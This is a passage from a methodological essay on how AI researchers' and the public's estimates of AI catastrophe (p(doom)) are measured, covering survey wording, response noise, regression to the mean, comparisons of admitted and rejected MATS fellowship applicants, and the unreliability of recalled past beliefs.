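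Another respondent answered 50%, then added that their answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading of the question. One person's answers on the same day thus differed threefold, about as much as the surveys differed from each other. A third respondent gave 56% but said it would be 38% if they took the words literally.

Clarke's team also asked respondents to choose from a list of percentages running from 0.0001% to 100%, with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%. Bensinger's survey left a blank space for the answer, and he suspected that Clarke's list had made low answers look normal. A randomised test in another field gives some reason to doubt that the list had much effect. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* collected predictions of the results of three development economics studies and randomly varied the format, for example by giving some people a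 slider and others a text box. These changes mostly made little difference to the forecasts, though the width of the slider was a partial exception. However, those forecasters were predicting the results of ordinary experiments, and people may rely more on the scale when they have little else to go on.

Finally, respondents could see that the survey came from Bensinger, who worked at MIRI and ran it because of a public argument in which he had defended high estimates. His questionnaire was also much shorter, so it may have reached busier people. A researcher who had helped to run the 2020 survey thought the gap came from a mixture of chance, definitions and Bensinger's identity.

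Nobody can work out how much each of these contributed, because they all changed at once. Giving each questionnaire to a random half of one group would have isolated the effect of the wording. Following the same people would not have been enough, because if a panel had used the 2020 question in its first wave and the 2021 question in its second, the average within-person change would have included the full effect of the new wording.

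Estimates also depend on the deadline in the question. When Clarke and his colleagues asked the same respondents about the next 50 years only, the median fell from 10% to 5% and the mean from 23% to 12%. A fixed deadline also gets closer between waves. "Before 2100" covered 74 years in 2026 and will cover 70 in 2030, so a person's estimate could fall slightly without any change of mind. "Within 50 years" keeps the length of the period constant but covers different years in each wave.

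### Experiments on wording

Randomised comparisons show more clearly what wording can do. In 2023 Grace and colleagues gave each AI researcher one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
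| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second row should not be higher than the first. But its median is twice as high, and the difference in means, 3.2 points, is more than two and a half times its standard error. The same pattern appeared in 2022, when the medians were also 5% and 10%. Perhaps the wording about losing control brings to mind a specific story that is easier to believe than a general statement. The 100-year limit did not change the median. Clarke's respondents may have halved their answers because they saw both horizons and could compare them.

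When the same AI researchers divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, they gave an extremely bad outcome a mean of 9%, below the 14% to 19% they gave when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. The five-way question included the assumption that human-level machines would exist, which should have raised the number.

Even when the wording stays fixed, the trend can depend on which question a researcher uses. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean estimate for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. These were repeated cross-sections, so the change in respondents may explain part of the fall, but within each year both questions drew on the same pool of people.

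The gap between groups also depends on whether researchers use medians or means. Kestin and Soares compared their audience's median of 50% with the AI researchers' 5%, a tenfold gap. The means of the two groups were 50.5% and 16.2%, a threefold gap, because a minority of AI researchers give very high numbers, which raise the mean but hardly affect the median.

The American public seems to express different beliefs about AI risk in words than in numbers. In an early survey that offered verbal options, about 66% called human extinction from AI "not at all likely", according to *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*. The next version asked for a percentage chance by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15% (Rethink Priorities, 2024). If the two samples held similar views, at least 16% of the public would both call extinction from AI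 "not at all likely" and give it a chance of 15% or more. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (2024) found a US median of 5% for human extinction this century from all causes, a third of the other survey's median for AI alone.

The largest effect on record comes from a public survey that accompanied the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. A sample of 912 college graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100. In a follow-up with the same sample, the institute listed rare events and their odds, such as death from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000), before asking people to answer in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result does not separate their effects.

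Grace doubts that this undermines the 5% median among AI researchers. She argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see why they would type 5. She adds that people who have thought a lot about AI's effects have presumably come across other rare risks, yet they give somewhat higher numbers than everyone else. She accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. This hardly affects the median, but it would matter in a study of how sceptics' estimates change.

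No one seems to have tried the "1 in X" format on AI safety researchers. An employee of the institute expected experts to be less sensitive to it because most already had views on the subject. A reader replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still make a massive difference.

### A percentage that was not a probability

The first LEAP survey in 2025 had a subtler problem. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, then asked members what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute asked indirectly so that it could later score the answers. But its report gave the average expert's answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress.

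An expert's probability of rapid progress can be very different from their forecast of the panel's vote on whether it happened. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to report it if it happens and 10% to report it if it doesn't. Their best forecast of the share reporting it is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. A colleague who thinks rapid progress is impossible, but expects about a quarter of the panel to report it mistakenly, would also answer 26%.

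After two readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its description of the result in December 2025, but it could not correct the answers. One superforecaster said he had misread the question and given his own probability, and others may have done the same. If some of them read the question correctly next time, their answers could change even if their expectations don't.

One reader had also objected that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, which might make fast progress seem normal. A researcher at the institute replied that members who expected slower progress could still choose the slow scenario as the best match. He said some respondents had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already happened.

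### What unsteady answers do to a panel

Even if the question never changes, few people will give exactly the same p(doom) twice. One way to describe this is to treat each answer as a settled view plus a random error:

answer = settled view + error

If the errors in two waves are unrelated and equally large, then

variance of observed change = variance of real change + 2 × variance of error.

If nobody changes their mind and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the observed changes will have a standard deviation of about 14 points. Nearly half the panel will then seem to have moved by more than 10 points.

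Random error distorts averages much less than individual answers, because upward and downward errors tend to cancel out. The formula that splits a change in the field's mean into within-person change, entry and exit uses only averages, so random error makes its terms less precise but doesn't bias them. It does bias the results when a researcher counts how many people changed their minds or sorts people by their first answer.

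Take 300 imaginary researchers, of whom 100 have a settled view of 20%, 100 of 35% and 100 of 50%. Each time someone asks, half of each group give their settled view, a quarter say 15 points more and a quarter say 15 points less. Now sort them by their first answer and ask again:

| First answer | People | Mean, first survey | Expected mean, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 100 | 53.75% | 46.25% |
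| 35% | 100 | 35% | 35% |
| 20% or less | 100 | 16.25% | 23.75% |
| Everyone | 300 | 35% | 35% |

The most worried third fall by 7.5 points and the least worried third rise by 7.5, although nobody has changed their mind. This is regression to the mean. The top group includes people whose settled view is 35% or 50% but who happened to answer high the first time, and most of them will answer lower when asked again. The gap between the top and bottom groups shrinks from 37.5 points to 22.5. If a researcher had arranged debates between the two groups in the meantime, they might credit the debates for the change.

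Regression to the mean could also be mistaken for socialisation. If a researcher followed only the newcomers who gave low estimates in their first week, the newcomers' average estimate would rise by the second survey even if their colleagues had not influenced them.

Regression to the mean depends on using the same answer both to choose people and as their starting point. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the organisers had reasons to expect high or low estimates from the participants before the project began. If they chose people based on those earlier impressions and then recorded fresh opening estimates, some of the regression had already happened by then, so it can explain less of the worried group's fall from 25% to 20%.

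A comparison group does not automatically fix this, and a badly chosen one can make it worse. With bell-shaped errors, a person's expected second answer is

group mean + r × (first answer − group mean),

where r, the reliability, is the share of the variation in first answers that reflects real differences between people. Suppose r is 0.7, AI safety workers average 25% and outsiders average 5%. A researcher pairs a worker who answered 20% with an outsider who also answered 20%. The worker's expected second answer is 21.5% and the outsider's is 15.5%. A gap of six points has opened between them, and it looks just like the effect of working in the field. Applicants to the same training programme are a safer comparison because they come from one pool with one average.

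### Making the question steadier

The simplest precaution is to write one question that states the outcome, the cause and the deadline, and to keep its wording the same in every wave. Grace's team tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, which would probably have caught the confusion over "drastically less". If a question has to change, random halves of the panel can answer the old and new versions in the same wave to measure the effect of the new wording. Grace and colleagues did this when they added an example to their definition of AI safety research. The two versions produced similar answers, and the team combined them.

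A panel also needs to estimate the noise in its members' answers. It can do this by asking some members again after two weeks, when few are likely to have changed their minds. If their answers change with a standard deviation of 14 points over two weeks and 20 points over three years, the real changes over three years have a standard deviation of about √(20² − 14²), or 14 points. This method probably underestimates the noise, because some people will remember their first answers. Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty accounts for half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, but this does not measure the noise, because a person can be very unsure about the future and still give the same number every time.

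Averaging the answers to several related questions also reduces error. If four questions have unrelated errors, their average has half the error of a single question. The gain is smaller if all four share a confusing word, because a person who misreads it once will probably misread it every time. Researchers could try several formats on the same people to find out which gives the steadiest answers. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* made a similar comparison between two ways of asking for a forecast, using data from 1,147 people who completed five surveys.

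Log-odds suit errors that grow with the size of the estimate, but they give heavy weight to differences between tiny probabilities, which the format of the question may affect most. A move from 1% to 0.01% counts about as much on this scale as a move from 1% to 50%, and an answer of 0% has no log-odds. One remedy is to set a floor, such as 0.1%, raise every lower answer to it, and check whether a different floor changes the conclusion.

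## Applicants to AI safety fellowships and courses

The best time to ask people for their p(doom) is when they apply to enter the field, before future colleagues can influence their answers. Rejected applicants make a natural comparison group because they fill in the same form in the same weeks as accepted ones and have seen the same news. Few applicants skip a question on an application they care about, whereas most people ignore survey invitations. The organisers also have every applicant's email address and can ask again later.

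Even a survey at the time of application comes late for people who have been reading about AI risk for years. But applicants' answers can show how high their estimates already were when they applied, and whether estimates then rise faster among those admitted than among those rejected.

### How MATS chose its fellows in 2026

MATS is a research fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with about 100 AI safety mentors. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how MATS chose the group that started in summer 2026. It is a set of 31 analyses with no named author or publisher, hosted on a general web-hosting service.

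The analyses almost certainly come from inside MATS, since they use application records and mentors' private ratings, and the writer recommends changes for the next round. Working notes left in the text, such as "Saved to project memory", suggest that an AI assistant did much of the writing. Some of the figures conflict. The description of the process puts about 600 people in the final stage, but the count of applications puts 804 there. The number on the largest track, empirical research, is 638 in one analysis and 791 in others. The overall counts agree with one another, so they are probably more reliable than the subgroup figures.

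MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes three stages. Applicants first submitted their background and motivation, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. A model then scored the rest on their skills. On the empirical track, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical ability for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Most of those who went on to the final stage did so because of this score. There they applied to particular "streams", each led by one or more mentors, and each stream ranked the applicants it wanted. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers:

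| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Appeared in at least one stream's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 people in the rankings went on a waiting list.

Beliefs about AI risk probably matter most when people decide whether to apply. All 2,203 applicants were willing to spend months on AI safety research, and their application forms can't show how they differ from people who never considered it.

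Beliefs may also affect who gets in. MATS asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored each applicant from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking matched a reference order. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth by score appeared in a stream's ranking of applicants, compared with 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Combining the figures for all five groups gives an average score of about 69 for all applicants and 77 for those the streams ranked.

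That doesn't prove that mentors preferred worried applicants. People who know the field well may match the reference order more closely and also have done more relevant research. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* tested this among final-stage applicants on the empirical track. When one applicant ranked by a stream was paired with one ranked by none, the skills score identified the ranked applicant 67.8% of the time. Adding the risk score raised this to 70.5%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. A ranking of risks also differs from a p(doom), since two people can both put loss of control first while one gives it a 50% chance and the other 1%.

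Beliefs about AI risk may also affect who accepts an offer. The published counts stop at offers, so they don't show whether people who declined were less worried. Some may have been more committed, and declined because they had since found a full-time job in AI safety.

### Seventeen programmes without a comparison group

MATS rejected more than 2,000 applicants in 2026 and could ask any of them a year later what they think about AI risk. Also in 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited what 17 of the field's talent programmes had published about their results, including MATS, the course provider BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a comparison group of any kind or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking participants. Only two gave the response rate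 for the survey behind their claims.

The audit was about careers, but a programme that has never compared the careers of the people it accepted and rejected is unlikely to have compared their beliefs. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's leaders, replied that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field, had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but published none. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps and was not among the 17, responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next intake.

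Others in the discussion suggested that MATS should choose among its best applicants by lottery for one round. Admission within that group would then be random, so any later difference in beliefs between those admitted and those rejected, beyond what chance could produce, would be an effect of admission.

Kidd objected to a trial because mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and the best of them won't work with people they didn't pick. He also expects human-level AI within a few years, so he thinks even one slightly weaker group could be too great a loss. And the results he cares about most, such as new research organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear. One of the people who wanted a trial also felt it would be unfair for the strongest applicant to lose a place by bad luck. Another replied that if the ranking of the top candidates is mostly noise, a lottery announced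 in advance is no less fair.

The objection about mentors is the hardest to answer, since MATS would have little to offer without them. The delay matters less for a study of beliefs, because organisers can ask for a p(doom) on the last day of the programme. The auditor's proposal also avoids the problem with mentors, because it would compare people who were narrowly accepted with people who were narrowly rejected, without changing who gets a place.

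### A near-miss study of beliefs

The auditor meant this design for studying careers, but it would also work for p(doom). The organisers would put one fixed question on the application form and hide the answers from the people deciding whom to admit. They would ask every applicant again 12 and 24 months later, regardless of whether they got in or what they were doing by then. They would then compare the change in p(doom) between applicants on either side of the admission cutoff.

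People just above and just below a cutoff should be much alike. Chen, Lin and Wang relied on this when they compared Chinese students on either side of the exam score needed to study economics. The same may be true at MATS. In MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, information from the application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the year. Those figures cover only people who got in, so applications may separate strong candidates from weak ones better across the whole pool. Near the cutoff, though, applicants' ranking is probably close to random. Researchers could check this directly by comparing the average p(doom) that applicants on each side gave on the form, which should be about the same.

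The skills-score cutoff is a poor choice for this comparison. Although the score is numeric and hundreds of people fall on each side, most who just clear the cutoff fail at the next stage. MATS found that the lowest-scoring tenths of final-stage applicants almost never appeared in a stream's ranking. Comparing people just above and just below the cutoff would therefore mostly compare rejected applicants with each other.

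This cutoff also had exceptions. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 133 applicants reached the final stage because the language model had recommended them to particular streams, and another 14 because of a coding test. The analysis puts the cutoff at 0.00, but the 892 applicants it lists as rejected averaged 1.78. The two figures can't both be right on the same scale, so MATS would have to recover the actual rule before anyone could use it.

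A better comparison is between the 126 people with offers and the 63 on the waiting list, since at least one stream wanted each of them. Each stream ranks applicants separately, so the closest match is between the lowest-ranked person a stream accepted and the highest-ranked person it left on the waiting list.

Suppose the results after a year looked like this:

| | Offer | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
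| Mean p(doom) at application | 25% | 25% |
| Mean p(doom) 12 months later | 33% | 30% |
| Change | 8 points | 5 points |
| Share who joined the field | 90% | 40% |

Subtracting one change from the other gives three points. That is the effect of an offer, and it understates the effect of joining, because some people on the waiting list found another way in and some with offers didn't join. To correct for this, a researcher divides by the difference in how many joined:

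effect of joining = (8 − 5) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 6 points.

News then accounts for the remaining 2.6 points in each group. The 90% who joined in the first group add 5.4 points to its average, and the 40% who joined in the second add 2.4, which gives totals of 8 and 5 points.

The calculation assumes that an offer affects beliefs only by bringing people into the field, but rejection might also affect them. Someone who has just missed a place may take comfort in deciding that the danger was exaggerated, and their lower risk estimate would make the field's influence look larger than it is.

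The survey at 24 months would show whether a change had lasted. It would also bring the number of answers per person to three, counting the application form, which is enough for Kiley and Vaisey's test. People who joined, came to doubt the danger and left would be included too, as long as they still answered.

### Few people, second attempts and answers meant to please

The most obvious weakness is the small sample. Even if all 189 people answered, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 6.5 points or more between the two groups. With the shares in the example, joining would have to raise estimates by 13 points to produce a difference that large. Five rounds of the same size would lower these figures to about 3 and 6 points. Other programmes are smaller, with 30 people in a typical ARENA group and 12 to 16 at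 LASR Labs, so they would have to ask the same question and pool their answers.

Many rejected applicants also try again, and others join a different programme or start work on their own. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of MATS's applicants in 2026 had applied before. Streams ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Kidd has written that many of the people MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers, and that some already have experience in AI safety. The more rejected applicants join anyway, the smaller the difference in joining between the two groups, and the larger the sample the study needs. If 80% of the waiting list joined instead of 40%, the same six-point effect of joining would leave a gap of only 0.6 points between the groups.

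If the application form included a question about p(doom) every year, people who reapplied would give a second estimate without anyone having to track them down. But they would be a poor sample of rejected applicants, because anyone who had stopped worrying about AI would have little reason to reapply.

Applicants may also give the answer they think selectors want. MATS already scores how people rank AI risks, so applicants could reasonably guess that a high p(doom) helps. If everyone added ten points when applying and answered honestly a year later, people with places and people on the waiting list would both appear to fall by ten points, and comparing the two groups would cancel the error. The error wouldn't cancel, and would look just like socialisation, if people with places kept giving high answers to get a reference or a job while those on the waiting list no longer had a reason to.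 An outside researcher could hold the answers and promise applicants that no selector or employer would see them, though some might not believe it.

Even a large and honest study would describe only people who were keen enough to apply, close to the cutoff, and likely to join only if they got an offer. An organiser at ML4Good made the related objection that it runs its camps mainly for the three best participants out of about 15, and a comparison near the cutoff never includes anyone like them. This is a serious problem for measuring career impact, since a few people may account for most of it. It matters less for measuring beliefs, since there is no obvious reason for the strongest researchers to change their minds more than the rest.

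A bigger limitation is that most applicants have already heard the arguments. In the audience that Kestin and Soares polled, people who had heard only a little about AI risk raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. If fellowship applicants are like the second group, a near-miss study could find almost no effect even if the arguments had changed their minds years earlier.

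### Before-and-after data from courses

Introductory courses reach people sooner, so they should be better places to look for a change of mind. But neither BlueDot Impact nor any university AI safety group seems to have published its students' risk estimates from before and after a course. BlueDot's main published result is that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but BlueDot doesn't define such a role or say how many graduates it counted.

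Some data remain private. Alignment Jams were short research events open to anyone interested in AI safety. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the organisers wrote that they had recorded participants' attitudes before and after the first two events. They had also asked 70 people which arguments about AI risk had convinced them, and run a separate survey that included p(doom). They offered to share anonymised results privately with anyone interested. The article itself uses survey data from AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, but from that survey it reports only what 61 people planned to do next.

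The Center for AI Safety published results from ML Safety Scholars, a ten-week course it ran in 2022, mostly for undergraduates. Woodside reports in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that 44 of the 63 graduates said the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said a less important one. Every graduate answered, because the organisers wouldn't pay the final part of the stipend until they had.

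Another 41 students dropped out and don't appear in those figures. If none of them became more worried, the share who did would fall from 70% of graduates to 42% of everyone who started. Woodside doesn't list disagreement about the risk among the reasons for leaving, but 12 students wanted to spend their time on other things, and a few of them may have stopped finding the subject important.

The survey also asked about the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, but only at the end of the course. Before the course, two thirds of the graduates had read a book on AI safety, and 90% had had some contact with the field or with effective altruism. Woodside later thought the course should have included more of the counterarguments.

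Ordinary course evaluations can't fill the gap, because students complete them only once. In autumn 2025, 44 of the 65 students on an AI safety course at Harvard responded to the university's evaluation. Their comments suggest that a course can move people in either direction (Harvard, 2025). One student left with a stronger desire to work in AI safety, while another had learned "not to fear the rapid growth of AI".

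### Interviews with 97 AI researchers

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, did the longest follow-up of people hearing the arguments. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, almost all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading machine learning conferences. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous, and that such systems will have an incentive to prevent anyone from shutting them down.

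The researchers disagreed about whether either argument was valid. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 said they had changed their mind about something during the conversation. That share is probably too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to say yes.

When Gates emailed the researchers five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. People who had reported changing their mind during the interview were more likely to report a lasting effect (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). The researchers' views on the two arguments, and on when human-level AI might arrive, did not predict who would report one.

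This is better evidence that a conversation can have lasting effects than anything from Kestin and Soares's audience, because nobody questioned that audience again. But "a lasting effect on your beliefs" could mean more worry, less worry, or a new opinion about when AI will match humans. The researchers gave no p(doom) at either time, so nobody can calculate how much their views changed. They were also replying to the person who had made the case to them, so some may have said yes out of politeness. There was no comparison group either, so nobody knows how many similar researchers would have changed their views over the same months without an interview.

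The sample was probably more open to the arguments than AI researchers in general. Gates wrote that very few people replied to the invitation, which tilted the sample towards friendly people. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, though, so already being worried shouldn't have made people more likely to reply.

Gates contacted 86 of those who had agreed to an interview for the follow-up, and 82 replied after some reminders. Zhang and colleagues heard back from only about a quarter of their researchers after three years. But Gates waited only a few months and had already spoken to each person for most of an hour, whereas an organisation writing to its rejected applicants usually won't have had such a conversation with them.

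## Asking people what they used to believe

Researchers who have no old application form or survey to consult can ask people to recall what they used to believe. This gives them a past and a present answer in one sitting, so they don't have to trace anyone years later. The largest attempt among people close to AI safety is the 2019 Effective Altruism Survey, the source of the earlier figure that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause.

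Rethink Charity (2019) asked 2,513 self-identified effective altruists whether a different cause had been their top priority when they first got involved, and if so, which one. Of the 1,944 who answered, about 810 said yes. The survey team sorted 784 written descriptions of the old cause by hand. Global poverty accounted for 57% of them and climate change for 11%.

The question did not cover respondents' present cause, so the team inferred it from two other questions, one of which had respondents rate each cause on a scale. The team left out anyone who had given several causes the top rating. These exclusions, together with missing details, reduced the 810 to 572. Those who had started with global poverty now favoured a wide range of causes. AI was the most common, but far short of a majority.

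Respondents to the other question had to pick one of five broad options, and 53% of those who had changed cause picked the long-term future. That option covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, so 53% is not the share who moved to AI. Some respondents also seem to have counted climate change under it, since 46% of those who gave climate change their top rating picked the long-term future when they had to choose. The 53% could therefore include people who moved from poverty to climate change or from AI to pandemics.

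If accurate, the answers nearly separate selection from change of mind. Of the people who picked the long-term future, 55% said they had changed cause since joining, so the other 45% presumably arrived with the cause they have now. Of those who picked global poverty, 84% said they had never changed. But these figures depend on people's memories, and the survey team had no earlier answers to check them against.

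### Recall checked against earlier answers

Psychologists and political scientists have made that check on other subjects. In an experiment published in 1973, Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on several issues, including busing, the practice of transporting children to schools outside their neighbourhood for racial integration. Dean (2007), in *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, reports that when the students returned a couple of weeks later, the experimenters put supporters and opponents of busing into separate discussions. Each group included someone secretly working for the experimenters who had persuasive arguments ready for the other side, and both groups changed their minds.

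The students then tried to recall their original answers. Former opponents remembered being much more favourable to busing than they had been, and former supporters remembered being against it. A control group that had no discussion remembered its answers correctly, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the errors. The students also said the discussion had not significantly changed their views and had, if anything, confirmed them.

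People may forget a teenage opinion on busing more easily than a belief that led them to change careers. Dean suggests that people should more easily recall attitudes they have held for a long time and feel strongly about. The students also didn't know that anyone was trying to persuade them, whereas people who sign up for a course on AI risk can expect to hear a case for worrying. Still, some of the AI researchers who told Gates that their interview had not changed their minds may have been mistaken. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people are sometimes unaware that they have responded to something, or of what they responded to. Asking people what changed their minds is therefore no more reliable than asking whether they changed.

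Political panels allow the same check over several years. *Stability and change in political attitudes* (Markus, 1986) used interviews with American parents and their children in 1973 and 1982. In 1982, people gave their current positions on issues such as welfare spending and equality for women, and the positions they remembered holding in 1973. Their views had been fairly stable, but people thought their views had changed even less than they had, according to *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001). That paper found the same error among 163 Pennsylvania voters over two months of the 1996 presidential campaign. Those voters also underestimated beforehand how much their views would change.

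In *Reconstructing Past Partisanship*, Niemi, Katz and Newman (1979) counted the errors in people's memories of their party allegiance by comparing them with what the same people had told interviewers at the time. A change of allegiance means a move between Democrat, independent and Republican.

| | National sample, 1972–76 | High-school seniors of 1965, asked again in 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed, according to their answers at the time | 25.8% | 42.2% |
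| Remembered a change | about 5% | 25.2% |
| Share of changers who remembered no change | 91% | 67% |
| Share of non-changers who remembered a change | 4% | 16% |

In the national sample, nearly all the errors were failures to report real changes. The younger group made this error too, but also reported changes that did not show up in their earlier answers. Of the 460 young people who had changed, about 150 said so, as did about 100 of the 630 who had not. So roughly two in five of the reported changes did not match the earlier answers, although a few of these people may have switched and switched back. Effective altruists are mostly young too, and many joined as students.

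Party allegiance has only three categories in this comparison, whereas p(doom) runs from 0 to 100. Grady, Ditto and colleagues (2023) used a 0-to-100 scale in *From Primary to Presidency*. In May 2016 they asked 602 American adults how favourably they viewed four presidential candidates. Just before the November election, 414 of them rated the candidates again and tried to recall their May ratings. Democrats who had preferred someone other than Hillary Clinton gave her an average of 42 in May and 51 in the autumn. They remembered their May average as 47, so measuring the change from memory would have missed more than half of the rise.

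Across all four candidates, people's present ratings predicted their remembered ratings better than their original ratings did (standardised coefficients of 0.58 and 0.37). Confidence did not indicate accuracy, and the surer people were of their memory, the more closely it followed their present opinion. In a later round, Grady and colleagues explained this bias and asked people whether it might have affected them. Only 24% of the 326 who answered said it might have.

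### Why people also remember changes that never happened

People can overestimate as well as underestimate how much their opinions have changed, so a researcher can't treat a remembered change as a minimum. In 1989, the psychologist Michael Ross argued that people asked about an old opinion don't simply retrieve it. They start from what they think now, then adjust for how much they believe they have changed. Most people assume that most of their opinions have changed little, so they adjust little. But someone with a reason to expect a large change will make a large adjustment, whether or not the change took place.

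Many people believe that everyone grows more conservative with age. As Lowenthal and Loewenstein explain, this belief can lead older people to remember being more radical in their youth than they were. Consistent with this, the parents in Markus's families thought their politics had changed more since 1973 than their children thought theirs had, but the interviews showed no significant difference in how much the two generations had changed.

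That result suggests that a comparison group may not correct the errors in recalled estimates. If AI safety researchers believe that their work made them more aware of the risk, while other AI researchers believe their own views have barely changed, the first group will remember a larger rise in p(doom) even if both groups changed equally. Subtracting one group's remembered change from the other's would then show a socialisation effect that doesn't exist.

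A well-known story of this kind among effective altruists is that people shift from global poverty to AI. Hurford and Barnett set out to test it. In the 2019 survey, people who described themselves as highly engaged were more likely to report having changed cause. Longer or deeper involvement may have changed their minds, but it also gave them more chances to hear the story and fit their own past to it.

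Learning an outcome can also distort people's memory of the probability they gave it. Grady and colleagues cite a study of the 1984 presidential election in which people later remembered giving the winner a better chance than they actually had. This is hindsight bias, the feeling of having known it all along, and *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) lists distorted memory as one of its three components. No AI catastrophe has occurred to distort people's memory of their p(doom) directly. But someone who now feels that they saw ChatGPT coming may also wrongly remember having worried about AI before it appeared, so a worry caused by the news would look like an old belief.

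### Two opposite errors in p(doom)

Ross's account and the election study suggest a rough formula for what a person will remember:

recalled estimate = 0.4 × true past estimate + 0.6 × (present estimate − believed change)

The weights are close to the coefficients that Grady and colleagues found, though nobody has measured them for p(doom). Two imaginary researchers both give 30% today, while similar people outside the field have stayed at 5% throughout. Each researcher is 25 points above the outsiders. The part of that gap that existed when the researcher joined the field is selection, and the rest has developed since.

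When they joined, Anna gave 10% and Ben gave 20%. Anna thinks her views have been steady. Ben likes to tell people that he used to find the idea absurd, so he believes his estimate has risen by 25 points.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True estimate on joining | 10% | 20% |
| Estimate now | 30% | 30% |
| Believed change | 0 points | 25 points |
| Recalled estimate on joining | 22% | 11% |
| True selection and change | 5 and 20 points | 15 and 10 points |
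| Recalled selection and change | 17 and 8 points | 6 and 19 points |

Anyone who relied on Anna's and Ben's memories would mistake most of her change of mind for selection and most of his selection for a change of mind. They would conclude that Ben had moved more than twice as far as Anna, when she had moved twice as far as him. These errors nearly cancel in the average, which was 15% when they joined and is 16.5% as they recall it. A survey could therefore get the field's mean nearly right while being badly wrong about each person in it.

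Recall can also hide a change of mind among people who leave. Suppose someone estimated the risk at 30% while working in the field, then lost faith in the arguments, lowered their estimate to 5% and resigned. If they now think of themselves as a lifelong sceptic, the formula gives a remembered estimate of 15%. Their departure would look like selective exit, as if they had left early because they were never very worried, even though they changed their mind before leaving.

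### What recall is still good for

The same reasoning shows how far the 42% could be from the truth. Let c be the share of people who really changed cause, s the share of changers who say so, and f the share of non-changers who wrongly report a change. Then

reported share = s·c + f·(1 − c), and so c = (reported share − f) / (s − f).

The error rates from the party panels can't apply to effective altruists. Even if every effective altruist had changed cause, only 33% would have reported a change if they remembered as poorly as the young Americans. Effective altruists must either notice real changes more often or imagine changes more often. Both are plausible, since a new main cause may alter where someone donates or works, and the movement's conversion story may lead people to remember a change that didn't happen. If 90% of those who changed report it (s) and 30% of those who didn't change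 also report a change (f), the true share who changed is 20%. If s is 60% and f is 5%, the true share is 67%.

Researchers could measure s and f instead of guessing them if they had a validation sample, which consists of people whose original answers are on record and who try to recall them. The 184 people whom Hurford and Barnett matched between 2015 and 2017 could have served as one if they had been asked one more question in 2017, about how they had rated AI two years earlier. Since 43 of them had moved AI into or out of the top two categories, the estimate of s would have had a standard error of up to about eight percentage points, which is imprecise but good enough to tell 60% from 90%. People who keep answering surveys may remember their views better than those who don't, so the correction may fit them better than other respondents.

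Researchers have no obvious way to identify people with good memories. When Niemi and colleagues restricted their sample to people who followed public affairs most of the time, at least 14% still misreported their earlier allegiance.

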